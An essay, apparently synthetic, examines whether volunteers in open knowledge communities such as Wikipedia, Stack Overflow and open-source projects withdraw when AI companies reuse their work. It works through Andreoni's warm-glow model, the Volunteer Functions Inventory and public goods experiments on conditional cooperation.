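# Reciprocity, volunteer motivation and the withdrawal of contributors whose work is exploited, with open knowledge communities under AI pressure as the test case

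## What open knowledge communities are and what AI systems take from them

An open knowledge community is a group, mostly of volunteers, that produces text, code, images or data anyone may reuse. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Others are open-source software projects, Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and Unsplash, where photographers give their pictures away. AI companies draw on the work of all of them, and participation in some has dropped since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Economists and psychologists have found that many people help strangers without pay on condition that others do their share, so volunteers may be leaving because they feel used. Another possible explanation is that people need the sites less than they did.

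### How the communities work

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched Wikipedia in January 2001. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit funded mainly by readers' donations, runs the servers, while volunteers write the articles and most of the rules. According to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, the encyclopedia had over 66 million articles at the end of 2025 and more than 600,000 active users, meaning account holders who had made an edit in the past 30 days.

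Changes to most pages appear immediately, and other editors check them afterwards. They see each change in the article's public history, or on a personal list of articles they watch, and they leave it, improve it or undo it. When they disagree, they argue on the article's discussion page until they reach a consensus. Experienced editors can become administrators, who can delete pages and block users. Bots, which are automated programs approved by the community, do much of the upkeep, such as fixing links and undoing vandalism. They made nearly 40% of all edits in 2024.

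A company owns Stack Overflow, but its users write the content and check it, mostly by voting. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) describes how votes move posts up or down in the site's rankings and add to their authors' reputation scores, with ten points for each upvote on a question. Reputation earns users the right to comment, vote and edit other people's posts, so the checking falls to people who have already contributed. Most users never earn these rights, and only a minority of those who ask a question come back to do anything else.

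In open-source software the code is public, and anyone may use or change a copy of it. To change the official version, an outsider sends in a pull request, a proposed set of changes. A maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project) reads it, asks for corrections and accepts or refuses it. This checking happens before publication and takes up the time of a small group. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) is by a maintainer of Apache DataFusion, an engine for querying data. Lamb used to put newcomers first because the project needed their code and because teaching them was an investment in the community. Students and hobbyists got a free education in return. Many people work on large projects as part of a paid job, so "volunteer" describes them less well than it describes Wikipedia's editors.

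Unsplash involves the least joint work, because no one edits anyone else's photographs. Photographers upload pictures that anyone may download for free, and the site's staff choose some to feature. The photographers get attention, which may lead to paid jobs. Getty Images, a commercial picture agency, has owned the site since 2021.

A small number of people make most of the edits to Wikipedia. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the English edition's whole history up to January 2025 and found that editors with more than 1,000 edits each were 0.08% of all editors but made 61% of the edits to articles. These figures exaggerate the gap because they include bots, which raise the top group's share, and count each internet address used to edit without an account as a separate editor, which inflates the total number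 of editors. But *Teams without teams* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's medical articles that excluded bots, still found that about two-thirds of editors had made only one edit. An edit may be a comma or several paragraphs, so occasional contributors may have written more of the text than either study's figures suggest.

### Public goods, free riders and open licences

A public good is something anyone can use without leaving less for others, such as street lighting or a Wikipedia article. A free rider benefits from a public good without contributing to it. Economists worry about free riders because each person has a reason to leave the work to others, and if everyone does so, the work never gets done. The term does not by itself imply wrongdoing. Most Wikipedia readers are free riders by this definition, and few editors hold it against them, since they write the encyclopedia for people to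 read.

The articles are a public good, but the servers and the volunteers' time are not, because a server can answer only so many requests at once and a maintainer who spends an hour on one pull request can't spend it on another. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), three members of the Wikimedia Foundation's staff, write in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that "our content is free, our infrastructure is not."

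Ordinary readers also give something back without meaning to, because they notice mistakes and a few of them become editors or donors. Free riding is therefore too broad a term for what people object to in AI companies. A narrower term is reuse without return, the use of contributed work by someone who gives back no credit, money, labour or readers. A search engine writes nothing for Wikipedia, but it returns readers when it sends people to an article. A company that subscribes to Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service, returns money. A company that trains a chatbot on the article, pays nothing and neither names nor links to the article is clearly reusing it without return.

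Such a company may still be acting within the permission that the volunteers gave. Copyright law normally forbids people to copy a work without its author's consent, but contributors to these sites publish under an open licence, which gives everyone standing permission to reuse the work, often on certain conditions. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow both use the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Its attribution clause requires anyone who passes the work on to credit the source, link to the licence and say whether they have changed anything. Its share-alike clause requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to offer it on the same terms. A publisher may therefore sell a book of Wikipedia articles without asking or paying anyone, so long as the book gives credit and its buyers may copy the text in turn.

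Other communities ask for less, or for something different. Many open-source projects use short licences, such as the MIT licence, which only require reusers to keep the copyright notice and licence text. The GNU General Public License adds a share-alike rule for code. Unsplash requires no credit. Its licence allows free use, including commercial use, and mainly forbids selling unaltered copies or using the pictures to build a competing photo service.

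The conditions of a Creative Commons licence apply only where the reuser would otherwise need the author's permission. Lawyers dispute whether a company needs permission to train a model on public text, and whether a model's answer can count as an adaptation of the text it was trained on. If the company needs no permission, the licence does not require it to give credit.

Volunteers usually cannot take back work they have licensed. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. An author may stop offering a work, but everyone who already has a copy keeps the right to use it as long as they follow the conditions. Text on a wiki is also hard to remove in practice, because later editors have built on it. If an editor deletes their old contributions in protest, someone will probably restore them. A photographer can delete a picture from Unsplash, but people who downloaded it may still have their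 copies.

This permanence also protects volunteers. HaeB, who works on *The Signpost*, the Wikipedia editors' own newspaper, argued this in a comment beneath the article by Mueller and colleagues. The Foundation's guiding principles uphold the right of outsiders to copy its projects wholesale "regardless of motivation or purpose", and HaeB noted that they make no exception for commercial gain or AI training. This right lets a community that disagrees with its host leave and take a copy of the whole encyclopedia. Spanish-language editors did so in 2002, partly because they feared advertising, and HaeB thinks the possibility of leaving is very likely a major reason why Wikipedia carries no advertisements today. But a single volunteer who dislikes what a company does with their past contributions can only stop making new ones.

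### What AI does to the communities

Developers train AI models on the volunteers' work. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Open communities supply a lot of that writing because their text is plentiful, fairly reliable and easy to get. Wachs and colleagues report that the Pile, a widely used public training collection from 2020, gives about 3.4 times as much weight to text from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, as to text from Wikipedia. Many systems also fetch web pages when a user asks a question and compose an answer from them.

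Those answers can replace a visit. Google now puts AI Overviews, short machine-written summaries, above many of its search results, which gives readers less reason to click on the pages behind them. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a University of Washington paper put the loss at about 5% of Wikipedia's visits from search; Google disputes the measure. The Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visits will lead to fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

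AI also adds to the communities' expenses and workload. The bandwidth that Wikimedia sites use for images and video grew by half between January 2024 and the spring of 2025, mainly because of crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Open-source maintainers receive large numbers of machine-made pull requests. A person has to read each one, even though a short prompt is enough to produce it. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes one account that sent DataFusion twelve pull requests in under three hours.

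The three pressures do harm in different ways. Crawlers and careless pull requests use up scarce server capacity and reviewers' time, which would hurt the communities even if no volunteer minded. When a reader gets a summary instead of visiting the site, the community loses a possible future editor. Training on an article leaves the article intact, so any harm to the community must come from how people respond to the training.

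### The argument from reciprocity and its main rival

The view that volunteers are withdrawing because AI companies exploit their work breaks down into four premises:

1. Many contributors help on condition that others do their share.
2. They see AI companies' use of their work as taking without return.
3. Those who see it so contribute less.
4. The loss is large enough to damage the community.

If all four are true, an AI company can damage a community that it depends on while breaking no law and using nothing up.

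The argument starts with a premise about motives. Economists call people conditional cooperators if they contribute more when others contribute more, and less when others contribute less. For an editor, "others" may mean fellow editors, who are still doing their share, or everyone who benefits from the encyclopedia, including AI companies. The argument works only if editors respond to the wider group.

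The next claim is that contributors believe the companies treat them unfairly, whether or not the companies really do. An editor who wants knowledge to spread as widely as possible might be pleased to learn that a chatbot had absorbed ten years of their articles. The argument also requires withdrawal, which means contributing less, or leaving, because of how one's help is treated. Resentment is not enough, because people keep doing many things they complain about.

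The size of the loss depends heavily on who leaves. Because a small core of editors does much of the work on Wikipedia, losing a few hundred of them could do more damage than losing many thousands of people who edit once. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 25 years of the English edition and found that the most active 1% of editors have made a growing share of the edits in most parts of the site they examined. They warn that if core contributors left, a large part of the work could be disrupted and the rest would fall on those who stayed.

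The main rival explanation is displacement, in which people participate less because they get what they need elsewhere, not because they feel exploited. A programmer who would once have posted a puzzling error message on Stack Overflow now pastes it into a chatbot. Someone who would have enjoyed answering the question never sees it, and the next person with the same problem finds no page about it. Wikipedia can lose contributions in a similar way when a reader who might have corrected a date never visits. In 2015, well before people used chatbots this way, Dario Taraborelli called the general pattern the paradox of reuse: the more useful a community's work is to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the community.

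Contributions to Stack Overflow had been falling for years before ChatGPT and fell faster afterwards, so chatbots can't explain the whole decline. The rest can come from displacement, where people ask a chatbot instead, from withdrawal, where contributors stop because they object to how their work is used, or from both. Both would lower monthly totals, but they should affect different people. If displacement is the cause, people who came for an answer should leave first, and activity should fall soonest in topics that chatbots handle well, whatever anyone thinks of AI companies. If withdrawal is the cause, the site should lose committed contributors who still have every practical reason to visit, and the losses should be heaviest among those who know their work was used to train AI. Credit or money might win back an offended volunteer, but neither gives a programmer a reason to post a question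 that a chatbot has already answered.

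## Why people give time and money without pay

A volunteer who corrects a date on Wikipedia may want the article to be right, enjoy having fixed it, or want other editors to notice. Economists call these motives pure altruism, warm glow and image. Each leads to a different reaction when a company profits from the correction.

A pure altruist cares only about the total good done, no matter who does it, and so has no reason to resent a company's profit. If a chatbot repeats a date the volunteer corrected to thousands of people who would never have opened the article, the correction has done more good than the volunteer expected, which is a reason to make another. But if the chatbot would have given the right date without the correction, the altruist may as well help somewhere else.

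Warm glow is the satisfaction a giver gets from the act of giving, apart from the good it does. In the simplest version of the theory, a company that later profits from the gift does not reduce that satisfaction, because it does not undo the act. People with image motives want others to see them as generous, skilled or successful. They lose recognition when a company repeats their work without naming them, even if the company makes no money from it.

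### Andreoni's model of giving

*Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) combines altruism and warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself, in one model. A donor's satisfaction, or utility, is U(x, G, g), where x is what the donor spends on private needs, G is the total that everyone gives to the charity, and g is the donor's own gift. The gift counts twice, once as part of G and once as g. A pure altruist's utility depends only on x and G, while the utility of someone moved only by warm glow depends only on x and g.

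The warm-glow model has no separate term for people's concern with their image. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, call warm glow "something of a black box" that may contain sympathy, guilt, obedience to a norm or the wish for approval. The model therefore separates people who care about the result from people who care about their own part in it, but does not explain why the second group cares.

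Economists distinguish pure altruists from donors who enjoy giving by asking what happens when a government taxes a donor and passes the money to a charity the donor already supports. Suppose the government takes 10 from the donor and gives it to the charity. A pure altruist will give 10 less, because the tax has changed only how the money reaches the charity. This leaves both the donor and the charity where they started, and is called complete crowding out. A donor who enjoys giving will cut the gift by less than 10, because paying a tax brings less of that pleasure than giving does.

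Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, illustrate the model with a formula that makes it possible to work the example through:

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Here α is the weight the donor puts on the total and β the weight on the donor's own gift. The logarithms make each extra unit worth less than the one before. With α = 0.4 and β = 0, the donor treats the other people's 20 as part of a joint budget of 120 and wants 40% of it, or 48, to go to the charity, so the donor gives 28. After the tax, the donor has 90 and the charity gets 30 from elsewhere. The joint budget is still 120 and the target is still 48, so the gift falls to 18.

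With a little warm glow added (β = 0.1), the gift starts at about 42.7 and falls to 34.8, a cut of 7.9 instead of 10. A donor moved by warm glow alone gives a fixed share of income, so someone who gave 28 out of 100 gives 25.2 out of 90. This cut of 2.8 happens only because the tax has left the donor poorer.

The answer also depends on how much other people already give. If they give 200 instead of 20, the pure altruist gives nothing, because the charity already has more than the total of 120 the altruist wants it to have. The donor with some warm glow still gives about 21.8, and the tax cuts this by only 2.9. The charity no longer needs this donor much, so the donor gives mostly for the pleasure of giving.

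The survival of large charities is hard to explain by altruism alone. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, points out that pure altruism implies that the share of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the population grows, which does not describe the American Red Cross or public radio. Wikipedia looks like another such case, but one editor's knowledge often can't replace another's the way one donor's money can. If only a few people know the history of a village well enough to write about it, even a pure altruist among them has a reason to contribute, however large the encyclopedia has become.

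### What happens when someone else pays

Andreoni ran the tax test in a laboratory with 108 students. He put them in groups of three and gave each student seven tokens to keep or invest in a common fund, with payoffs set so that players who cared only about their own earnings would each invest three. In some groups he imposed a tax by making the first two tokens compulsory. If the tax had fully replaced voluntary investment, all groups would have invested the same amount. The taxed students invested more in total, because the tax reduced voluntary investment by only 71.5% of its value. They were therefore motivated by something other than the total in the fund.

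Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues suspected that the results of tests like this one depend on how much others give, as the worked example implies. They paired each participant with a child whose home had burned, and let the participant pay for books that Red Cross volunteers would give the child. The experimenters were the only other source of money for those books, so they could set exactly how much others gave. When the experimenters took extra money from participants and gave it to the child, participants cut their own gifts by 97% of that amount if the experimenters were giving little, and by 82% if they were giving a lot. Warm glow also motivated giving, but its average weight was less than a twentieth of altruism's. About 9% of participants cared only for the act of giving, and the others divided roughly evenly between pure altruists and people with both motives.

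A setting with one child and one other donor is about as favourable to altruism as an experiment can be, because every gift visibly changes the result. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues do not extend their finding to every kind of charity, and other experiments point towards warm glow. In one that Andreoni and Payne describe, 57% of participants gave even though their gifts only replaced money the experimenter would have given, so the charity received the same sum either way. In another, researchers scanned participants' brains while money went from them to a charity, sometimes by choice and sometimes by compulsion. Brain activity indicated pleasure in both cases, and more when participants had chosen to give.

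Outside the laboratory, economists compare charities before and after they receive government grants. Andreoni summarises his own work and that of others in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Abigail Payne found that donations to American charities fell by about half the value of a grant. Andreoni and Payne later put the fall at about three-quarters of the grant in a study of more than 8,000 American charities, and at nearly the whole grant in Canada.

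These figures are weaker evidence for pure altruism than they seem, because charities that win a grant ease off their fundraising. This explained about 70% of the American fall and 64% of the Canadian one. Canadians who gave directly, rather than through a gala dinner or similar event, gave more after a grant, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the charity was good. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith found something similar in Britain when they compared charities that won lottery grants with charities that had similar scores and lost. The winners' total income rose enough to show that the grants did not drive out other money, and the gains were clearest among small charities.

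Other reviews also find mixed results. In *Government support and charitable donations*, a pooled analysis of earlier research, about two-thirds of the estimates show donations falling as government support rises. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking set out four theories of the link and conclude that none explains the mixed results. There is less evidence on volunteering. According to IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, most comparisons between countries show that government spending reduces volunteering little or not at all, though one study of 24 rich countries from 1981 to 2000 found that people became less likely to volunteer as social spending rose.

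These tests all vary how much other people give, but not how much they take. They fit one effect of AI quite well, because a chatbot that answers programming questions, like a grant, supplies the same good from another source. If altruists then answer fewer questions, that is closer to displacement than to withdrawal. The Canadian and British results suggest that the opposite can also happen. Some volunteers may take an AI company's demand for their articles as evidence that the articles are worth writing.

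Evidence on image comes from an experiment in which Andreoni and two colleagues placed Salvation Army bell ringers at the entrances of an American grocery store. When a ringer stood at one door and said "Please give today" to passers-by, traffic through the other door rose by 30%. When ringers covered both doors, asking aloud nearly doubled donations. Some people gave because they found it hard to refuse a request in person, and would have avoided it if they could. No one asks Wikipedia editors in person, and anyone can leave the site unnoticed, so this kind of pressure probably explains little of what editors do. Editors who care about their image want the esteem of other editors, who can see their whole record.

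### The Volunteer Functions Inventory

Economists infer motives from what people do with money. Psychologists more often ask volunteers directly, and many use the Volunteer Functions Inventory, a questionnaire published in 1998. Clary, Snyder and colleagues, in *Understanding and Assessing the Motivations of Volunteers*, started from the idea that people do the same work for different reasons. They proposed six functions that volunteering can serve:

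- **Values:** acting on one's concern for other people.
- **Understanding:** learning things and using skills.
- **Social:** doing what friends do or think well of.
- **Career:** gaining experience and contacts.
- **Protective:** escaping guilt or one's own troubles.
- **Enhancement:** feeling needed and thinking better of oneself.

The questionnaire lists 30 reasons for volunteering, five for each function, such as "I feel compassion toward people in need" and "Volunteering makes me feel needed". Respondents rate how important or accurate each reason is from 1 to 7, and their score for a function is the average of its five ratings. The values function comes closest to altruism and the enhancement function to warm glow, while the social and career functions include much of what economists mean by image. Among 467 volunteers at five organisations in Minneapolis and St Paul, values scored highest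 at 5.82, followed by understanding at 4.91. Career scored only 2.74, compared with 4.54 among students at a nearby university, most of whom were much younger.

Clary and colleagues expected volunteers to be happier and more likely to continue when the work gave them the benefits they wanted. They tested this on 61 older hospital volunteers and 369 business students whose degree required 40 hours of community service. In both groups, they compared people who rated a function of volunteering highly and received the matching benefit with everyone else. The students with a match were more satisfied on all six functions and more inclined to volunteer again, even five years ahead. Among the hospital volunteers, the pattern was clear only for values and enhancement.

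Clary and colleagues recorded satisfaction and intentions, not who stayed, so the common summary that "volunteers stay when the work serves their motive" goes further than the evidence. Their averages also don't show that the match itself matters. Students who could express their values in the work scored higher on long-term intention to volunteer than those who could not, by 0.38 among students who cared a lot about values and by 0.58 among those who cared less. A good experience seems to have encouraged both groups. If so, contributors who lose credit for their work may become less keen even if they did not join for the credit.

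### What Wikipedia editors and programmers say about their motives

Oded Nov's *What Motivates Wikipedians?* (2007) applied the inventory to 151 editors of the English edition and added two reasons, fun and ideology (the belief that information should be free). These ranked highest, while social, career and protective reasons ranked lowest. Editors who rated fun highly also spent more hours editing, but those who rated ideology highly did not.

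Open-source programmers gave a similar account in the same period. For *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 developers on 287 projects. How creative developers felt while doing the work was the best predictor of the hours they put in. Many also needed the software themselves, and about 40% were paid for the work, so only some of them were volunteers.

Marco Gerosa and colleagues asked the question again in 2021 in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, a survey of 242 open-source contributors. Learning and intellectual stimulation still mattered, and contributors mentioned reputation and social reasons more often than in the early 2000s. Their reasons also changed as they kept contributing, with experienced contributors often moving towards altruism and newcomers towards career, fun, learning and fellowship. All three surveys predate ChatGPT, so the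 answers show what people wanted from the work before they had to think about chatbots trained on it.

The most common reason people come to question-and-answer sites is that they have a question. Among the motives of the minority who stay, Wachs and colleagues list practice, the chance to show employers their skills, reputation points, esteem, warm glow and the satisfaction of helping. These sites therefore depend on a steady supply of people who arrive without intending to contribute, some of whom later start to help.

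### How well stated motives predict contribution

Volunteers' questionnaire answers about their motives predict what they will do, but not very well. The broadest evidence is *Meta-analysis of Volunteer Motives Using the Volunteer Functions Inventory* (2022), which pools 61 studies with 38,327 participants. All six functions predicted how satisfied and committed volunteers were, whether they intended to continue and how often they volunteered. Effect sizes ranged from .12 to .44, which is weak to moderate, and the values function was by far the strongest predictor. Satisfaction and intention are easier to predict than behaviour because the same person reports both the motive and the outcome, often in the same mood.

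Finkelstein (2008), in *Volunteer Satisfaction and Volunteer Action*, studied 192 hospice volunteers, most of whom had served for a long time. Volunteers whose motives the work fulfilled were more satisfied, and satisfied volunteers gave more time. But motives and their fulfilment were at most weakly linked to the hours people gave or the years they stayed, and satisfaction did not predict how long they stayed.

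How volunteers are treated may matter more than why they joined. *Predictors of turnover amongst volunteers* (2024), another pooled analysis, lists poor communication, lack of support from the organisation and bad relations with its leaders among the factors most closely linked to volunteers leaving. These links don't prove cause, since volunteers who already plan to leave may judge their organisation more harshly. They also concern the organisation people volunteer for, whereas an AI company is an outsider, and an editor who resents it may still be on good terms with Wikipedia.

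Surveys of current volunteers also miss people who have already left. Nov found that editors who said they cared most about free information did not edit more than others, so a complaint that AI companies betray the ideal of free knowledge is weak evidence that the person complaining will stop editing.

### Which motives AI companies' use of the work threatens

The table relates each motive to three things that volunteers may lose or object to when AI companies use their work. The entries are inferences from what volunteers with each motive want, and apply where the motive is strong.

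| Motive | Lost credit | Lost readers | Others' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | No threat | A threat only if people end up worse informed | No threat |
| Warm glow | Slight threat | A threat if the giver can no longer picture someone to help | A threat if the company seems an undeserving recipient |
| Image and career | Serious threat | Serious threat, because the audience shrinks | No threat by itself |
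| Learning and fun | No threat | Slight threat | No threat |
| Company of other contributors | No threat | Slow threat, as fewer newcomers join | No threat |
| Own need for an answer or a tool | No threat | A threat if fewer people remain to help | No threat |
| Belief in free knowledge | A threat if the company ignores the licence | No threat if the knowledge still spreads | A threat if the company closes off what it builds |

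Losing credit can hurt contributors only where they were receiving it. Stack Overflow shows the author's name beside each answer, and Unsplash shows the photographer's name beside each picture. Wikipedia lists its editors on a history page that few readers open, so when a chatbot doesn't mention Wikipedia, the site loses more recognition than its editors do.

Learning and fun are the motives least likely to weaken when others profit from the work, and they rank among the strongest in the surveys. An editor who enjoys tracking down sources can go on enjoying it whatever a company does with the article. Such editors might still leave if the work became duller, for instance if they had to spend their time checking machine-generated text, but they would be leaving over the workload rather than anyone's profit.

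Profit by itself threatens very little in the table. Andreoni's formula explains this, since it has no term for what a third party gains. If profit does discourage volunteers, one way is by reducing their warm glow. Andreoni and Payne cite experiments by Konow, who found that people feel warmer about a gift when the recipient seems needier or more deserving. An editor who used to picture a student reading the article may feel less pleasure on learning that one of its most frequent visitors is a wealthy company's crawler. The other way is through reciprocity, because a person who helps on condition that others help will care what the company gives back.

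## Reciprocity, or helping on condition that others help

Reciprocity means treating people as they treat you or your group. Some people respond to how one person behaves and others to how a whole community behaves, so an AI company that gives nothing back will matter to some of them and not to others.

### The kinds of reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means helping people who have helped you and refusing to help those who have not. A maintainer practises this by reviewing a colleague's pull requests promptly because the colleague does the same. Generalized reciprocity means helping third parties because the group as a whole has helped you, or because you expect it to. A programmer who once got patient answers on Stack Overflow may now answer questions from beginners who never helped them.

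A strong reciprocator rewards people who cooperate and punishes people who don't, even at a personal loss and with nothing to gain from it later. In self-interested exchange, a person helps because they expect to get back more than they give. The two are hard to tell apart while people keep meeting. Among strangers who will never meet again, the self-interested person stops helping because nobody can repay the help, while the strong reciprocator still rewards a kindness. A consultant who answers questions on Stack Overflow to attract clients is acting out of self-interest, and will stop when the clients stop coming, however generous the other users are.

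*The determinants of trust*, which draws on representative samples from six OECD countries, uses conditional cooperation as a proxy for reciprocity, on the grounds that giving more when others do is much like rewarding them. But some conditional cooperators may not want to reward or punish anyone, and may only want to follow the group's norm or avoid being the only one who gives.

Altruists give less when others give more, whereas conditional cooperators give more. In the worked example of Andreoni's model, the pure altruist gave 28 when others gave 20, and nothing when others gave 200, because the charity already had enough. So if half of Wikipedia's editors left, the altruists who remained would have more reason to edit and the conditional cooperators would have less.

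### The linear public goods game

Economists measure conditional cooperation with a simple game. Four players start with 20 tokens each, worth real money, and each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever put it there. A player therefore ends with

payoff = 20 − own gift + 0.4 × (the sum of all four gifts)

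A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, but a token given to the project returns 0.4 to the giver and 1.6 to the group.

| What the players do | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four give everything | 32 | – |
| Three give everything, one keeps everything | 24 | 44 |
| One gives everything, three keep everything | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 0.6 more by keeping a token than by giving it. Players who understand this and care only about their own earnings will give nothing, and each of the four will end with 20 when they could have had 32.

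Most people give something, but the size of a gift does not show why they gave it. A player who gives 10 tokens may be an altruist, or may expect the others to give 10 as well. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these motives in an experiment with 44 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each student first chose an ordinary gift, then filled in a table of how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20, a technique economists call the strategy method. A die then picked one member of each group whose table counted, and the other three gave their ordinary gifts, so any answer could cost the student money. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could use a gift to build a reputation or to encourage generosity in a later round.

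Half of the students, 22 of the 44, were conditional cooperators. Another 13 were free riders, who wrote zero in all 21 places. Six gave more as others gave more, up to about 10 tokens, and then cut back. Three fitted none of these types.

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Most gave somewhat less, and only 11.9% of the entries in the group's tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

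Later experiments found similar proportions. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) repeated the exercise with 140 students and found that 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. A 2018 review by Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk put the average share of conditional cooperators across such experiments at 62%. People also seem to behave this way outside the laboratory. Fischbacher and Gächter cite field studies, including one in which Rachel Croson and Jen Shang found that donors tend to give less after hearing that someone else gave less than they did.

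### Why giving decays

When people play the game repeatedly, they give less and less. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combined data from 237 published games, which had 17,940 participants. On average, players gave 49% of their tokens in the first round and cut this by 2.4 percentage points in each later round.

Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline to the self-serving bias. Besides filling in the tables, their students played ten ordinary rounds in groups that changed each time, and guessed before each round what the others would give. The guesses were a mixture of the student's previous guess and what the others had given in the previous round. The gifts lay between the amount the student's own table implied for that guess and the guess itself.

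If everyone matched the others exactly, giving would stay where it began. But the average table followed the formula

own gift = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average gift

so players who expected the others to give 8 tokens would give about 4.4. In the next round the others notice, lower their expectations and undercut again.

The table below shows five rounds in four imaginary groups, all beginning at 8 tokens, the average first gift in the experiment. In the second column, everyone matches exactly. In the third, everyone follows the average formula and expects the others to give what they gave in the previous round. The fourth column uses Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates of how slowly guesses adjust and how closely gifts follow them, assuming that players also begin by expecting 8. The last column shows the gifts of three exact matchers in a group whose fourth member never gives anything.

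| Round | Exact matching | Average formula | Formula with slow adjustment | Three exact matchers and a free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations of this sort with their students' own tables. The simulated gifts followed the real ones closely when the simulation included slow adjustment, and fell too fast when it didn't. Replacing all the individual tables with the average one made little difference until the last rounds, so giving would decline even in a group with no free riders, though free riders speed up the fall. By the end, most students behaved much as selfish people would, even though they were not selfish.

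The last column also shows that giving depends on whom people include in the group. The three matchers would keep giving 8 tokens indefinitely if they compared themselves only with each other, but their giving collapses because they also count the free rider. Volunteers who compare themselves only with fellow editors could therefore behave very differently from those who also count the companies that use the articles, even in identical circumstances.

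### Punishment, and what people do without it

If three players in the basic game give and one does not, the three can respond only by changing what they put into a project that benefits all four. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter used the same game, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, but added punishment. After each round with punishment, players saw what each of the others had given and could pay to reduce a particular player's earnings. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round, and the price rose from one token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten. The same people played ten rounds with this option and ten without it.

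Players used punishment heavily, mostly against those who gave less than the rest of the group, though a player interested only in money would never have paid for it. In groups that changed every round, players gave an average of 19% of their tokens without punishment and 58% with it, compared with 38% and 85% in groups that stayed together. The changing groups give better evidence of strong reciprocity, because punishers paid to improve the behaviour of people they would probably not meet again, and others got the benefit.

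When players cannot punish each other, their only sanction against a free rider is to give less, which also hurts those who still give. Suppose three players give everything and the fourth keeps everything, so that the givers end up with 24 tokens each and the free rider with 44. If one giver stops in protest, the free rider drops to 36 and the two remaining givers drop to 16, so they each lose 8 tokens, as many as the free rider does. The protester rises to 36, which makes the protest look like greed, and the remaining givers may respond by giving less themselves.

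Open knowledge communities can punish their own members with little effort, by undoing edits, blocking accounts, voting answers down or closing pull requests. None of these sanctions affects a company that trains a model on a copy it has already downloaded. A strong reciprocator who resents such a company can contribute less, but this also harms readers and fellow volunteers, so anyone who cares about them has a reason to keep contributing.

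### Whether the players are reciprocating or confused

Maxwell Burton-Chellew of the University of Lausanne and several colleagues think economists have misread these games. In their view, many players wrongly believe that the most profitable gift depends on what the others give, as it would in a project that pays out only if enough people join. Such projects may be more familiar from ordinary life. Players with this belief match the others to make money. On this account, giving declines mainly because players gradually learn that it loses them money, not because other people disappoint them.

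One way to test this is to replace the other players with computers, which gain nothing from a gift. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found that people playing with computers divided into the same types as people playing with humans, and that those who misunderstood the game gave more. In a much larger test, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin had 845 participants fill in the Zurich table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that gave at random. About 76% were conditional cooperators with humans and 69% with computers, and average gifts to the computers were 89% as large as gifts to people. Only 7% were conditional cooperators with humans and gave the computers nothing, as someone who understood the game and cared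 about fairness to people would.

The 7% is a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who gave a computer even one token. Of the participants who gave something to people, 24% filled in both tables identically, so most treated people and computers differently. But the difference was small, as they gave people 34% of their tokens on average and computers 30%.

A second test varied what players learned between rounds. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), 616 students played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Those who saw only their own earnings cut their gifts from 49% to 18%. Those who saw only what the others had given, the information a conditional cooperator needs, cut theirs from 47% to 29%. Those who saw both also cut faster than those who saw only the gifts, although anyone who understands the rules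 can work out their earnings from the gifts. Afterwards, 72% said incorrectly that the most profitable gift in a single round always or sometimes depends on what the others give. Asked for their motive, 60% said they wanted to make as much money as possible or more money than the others.

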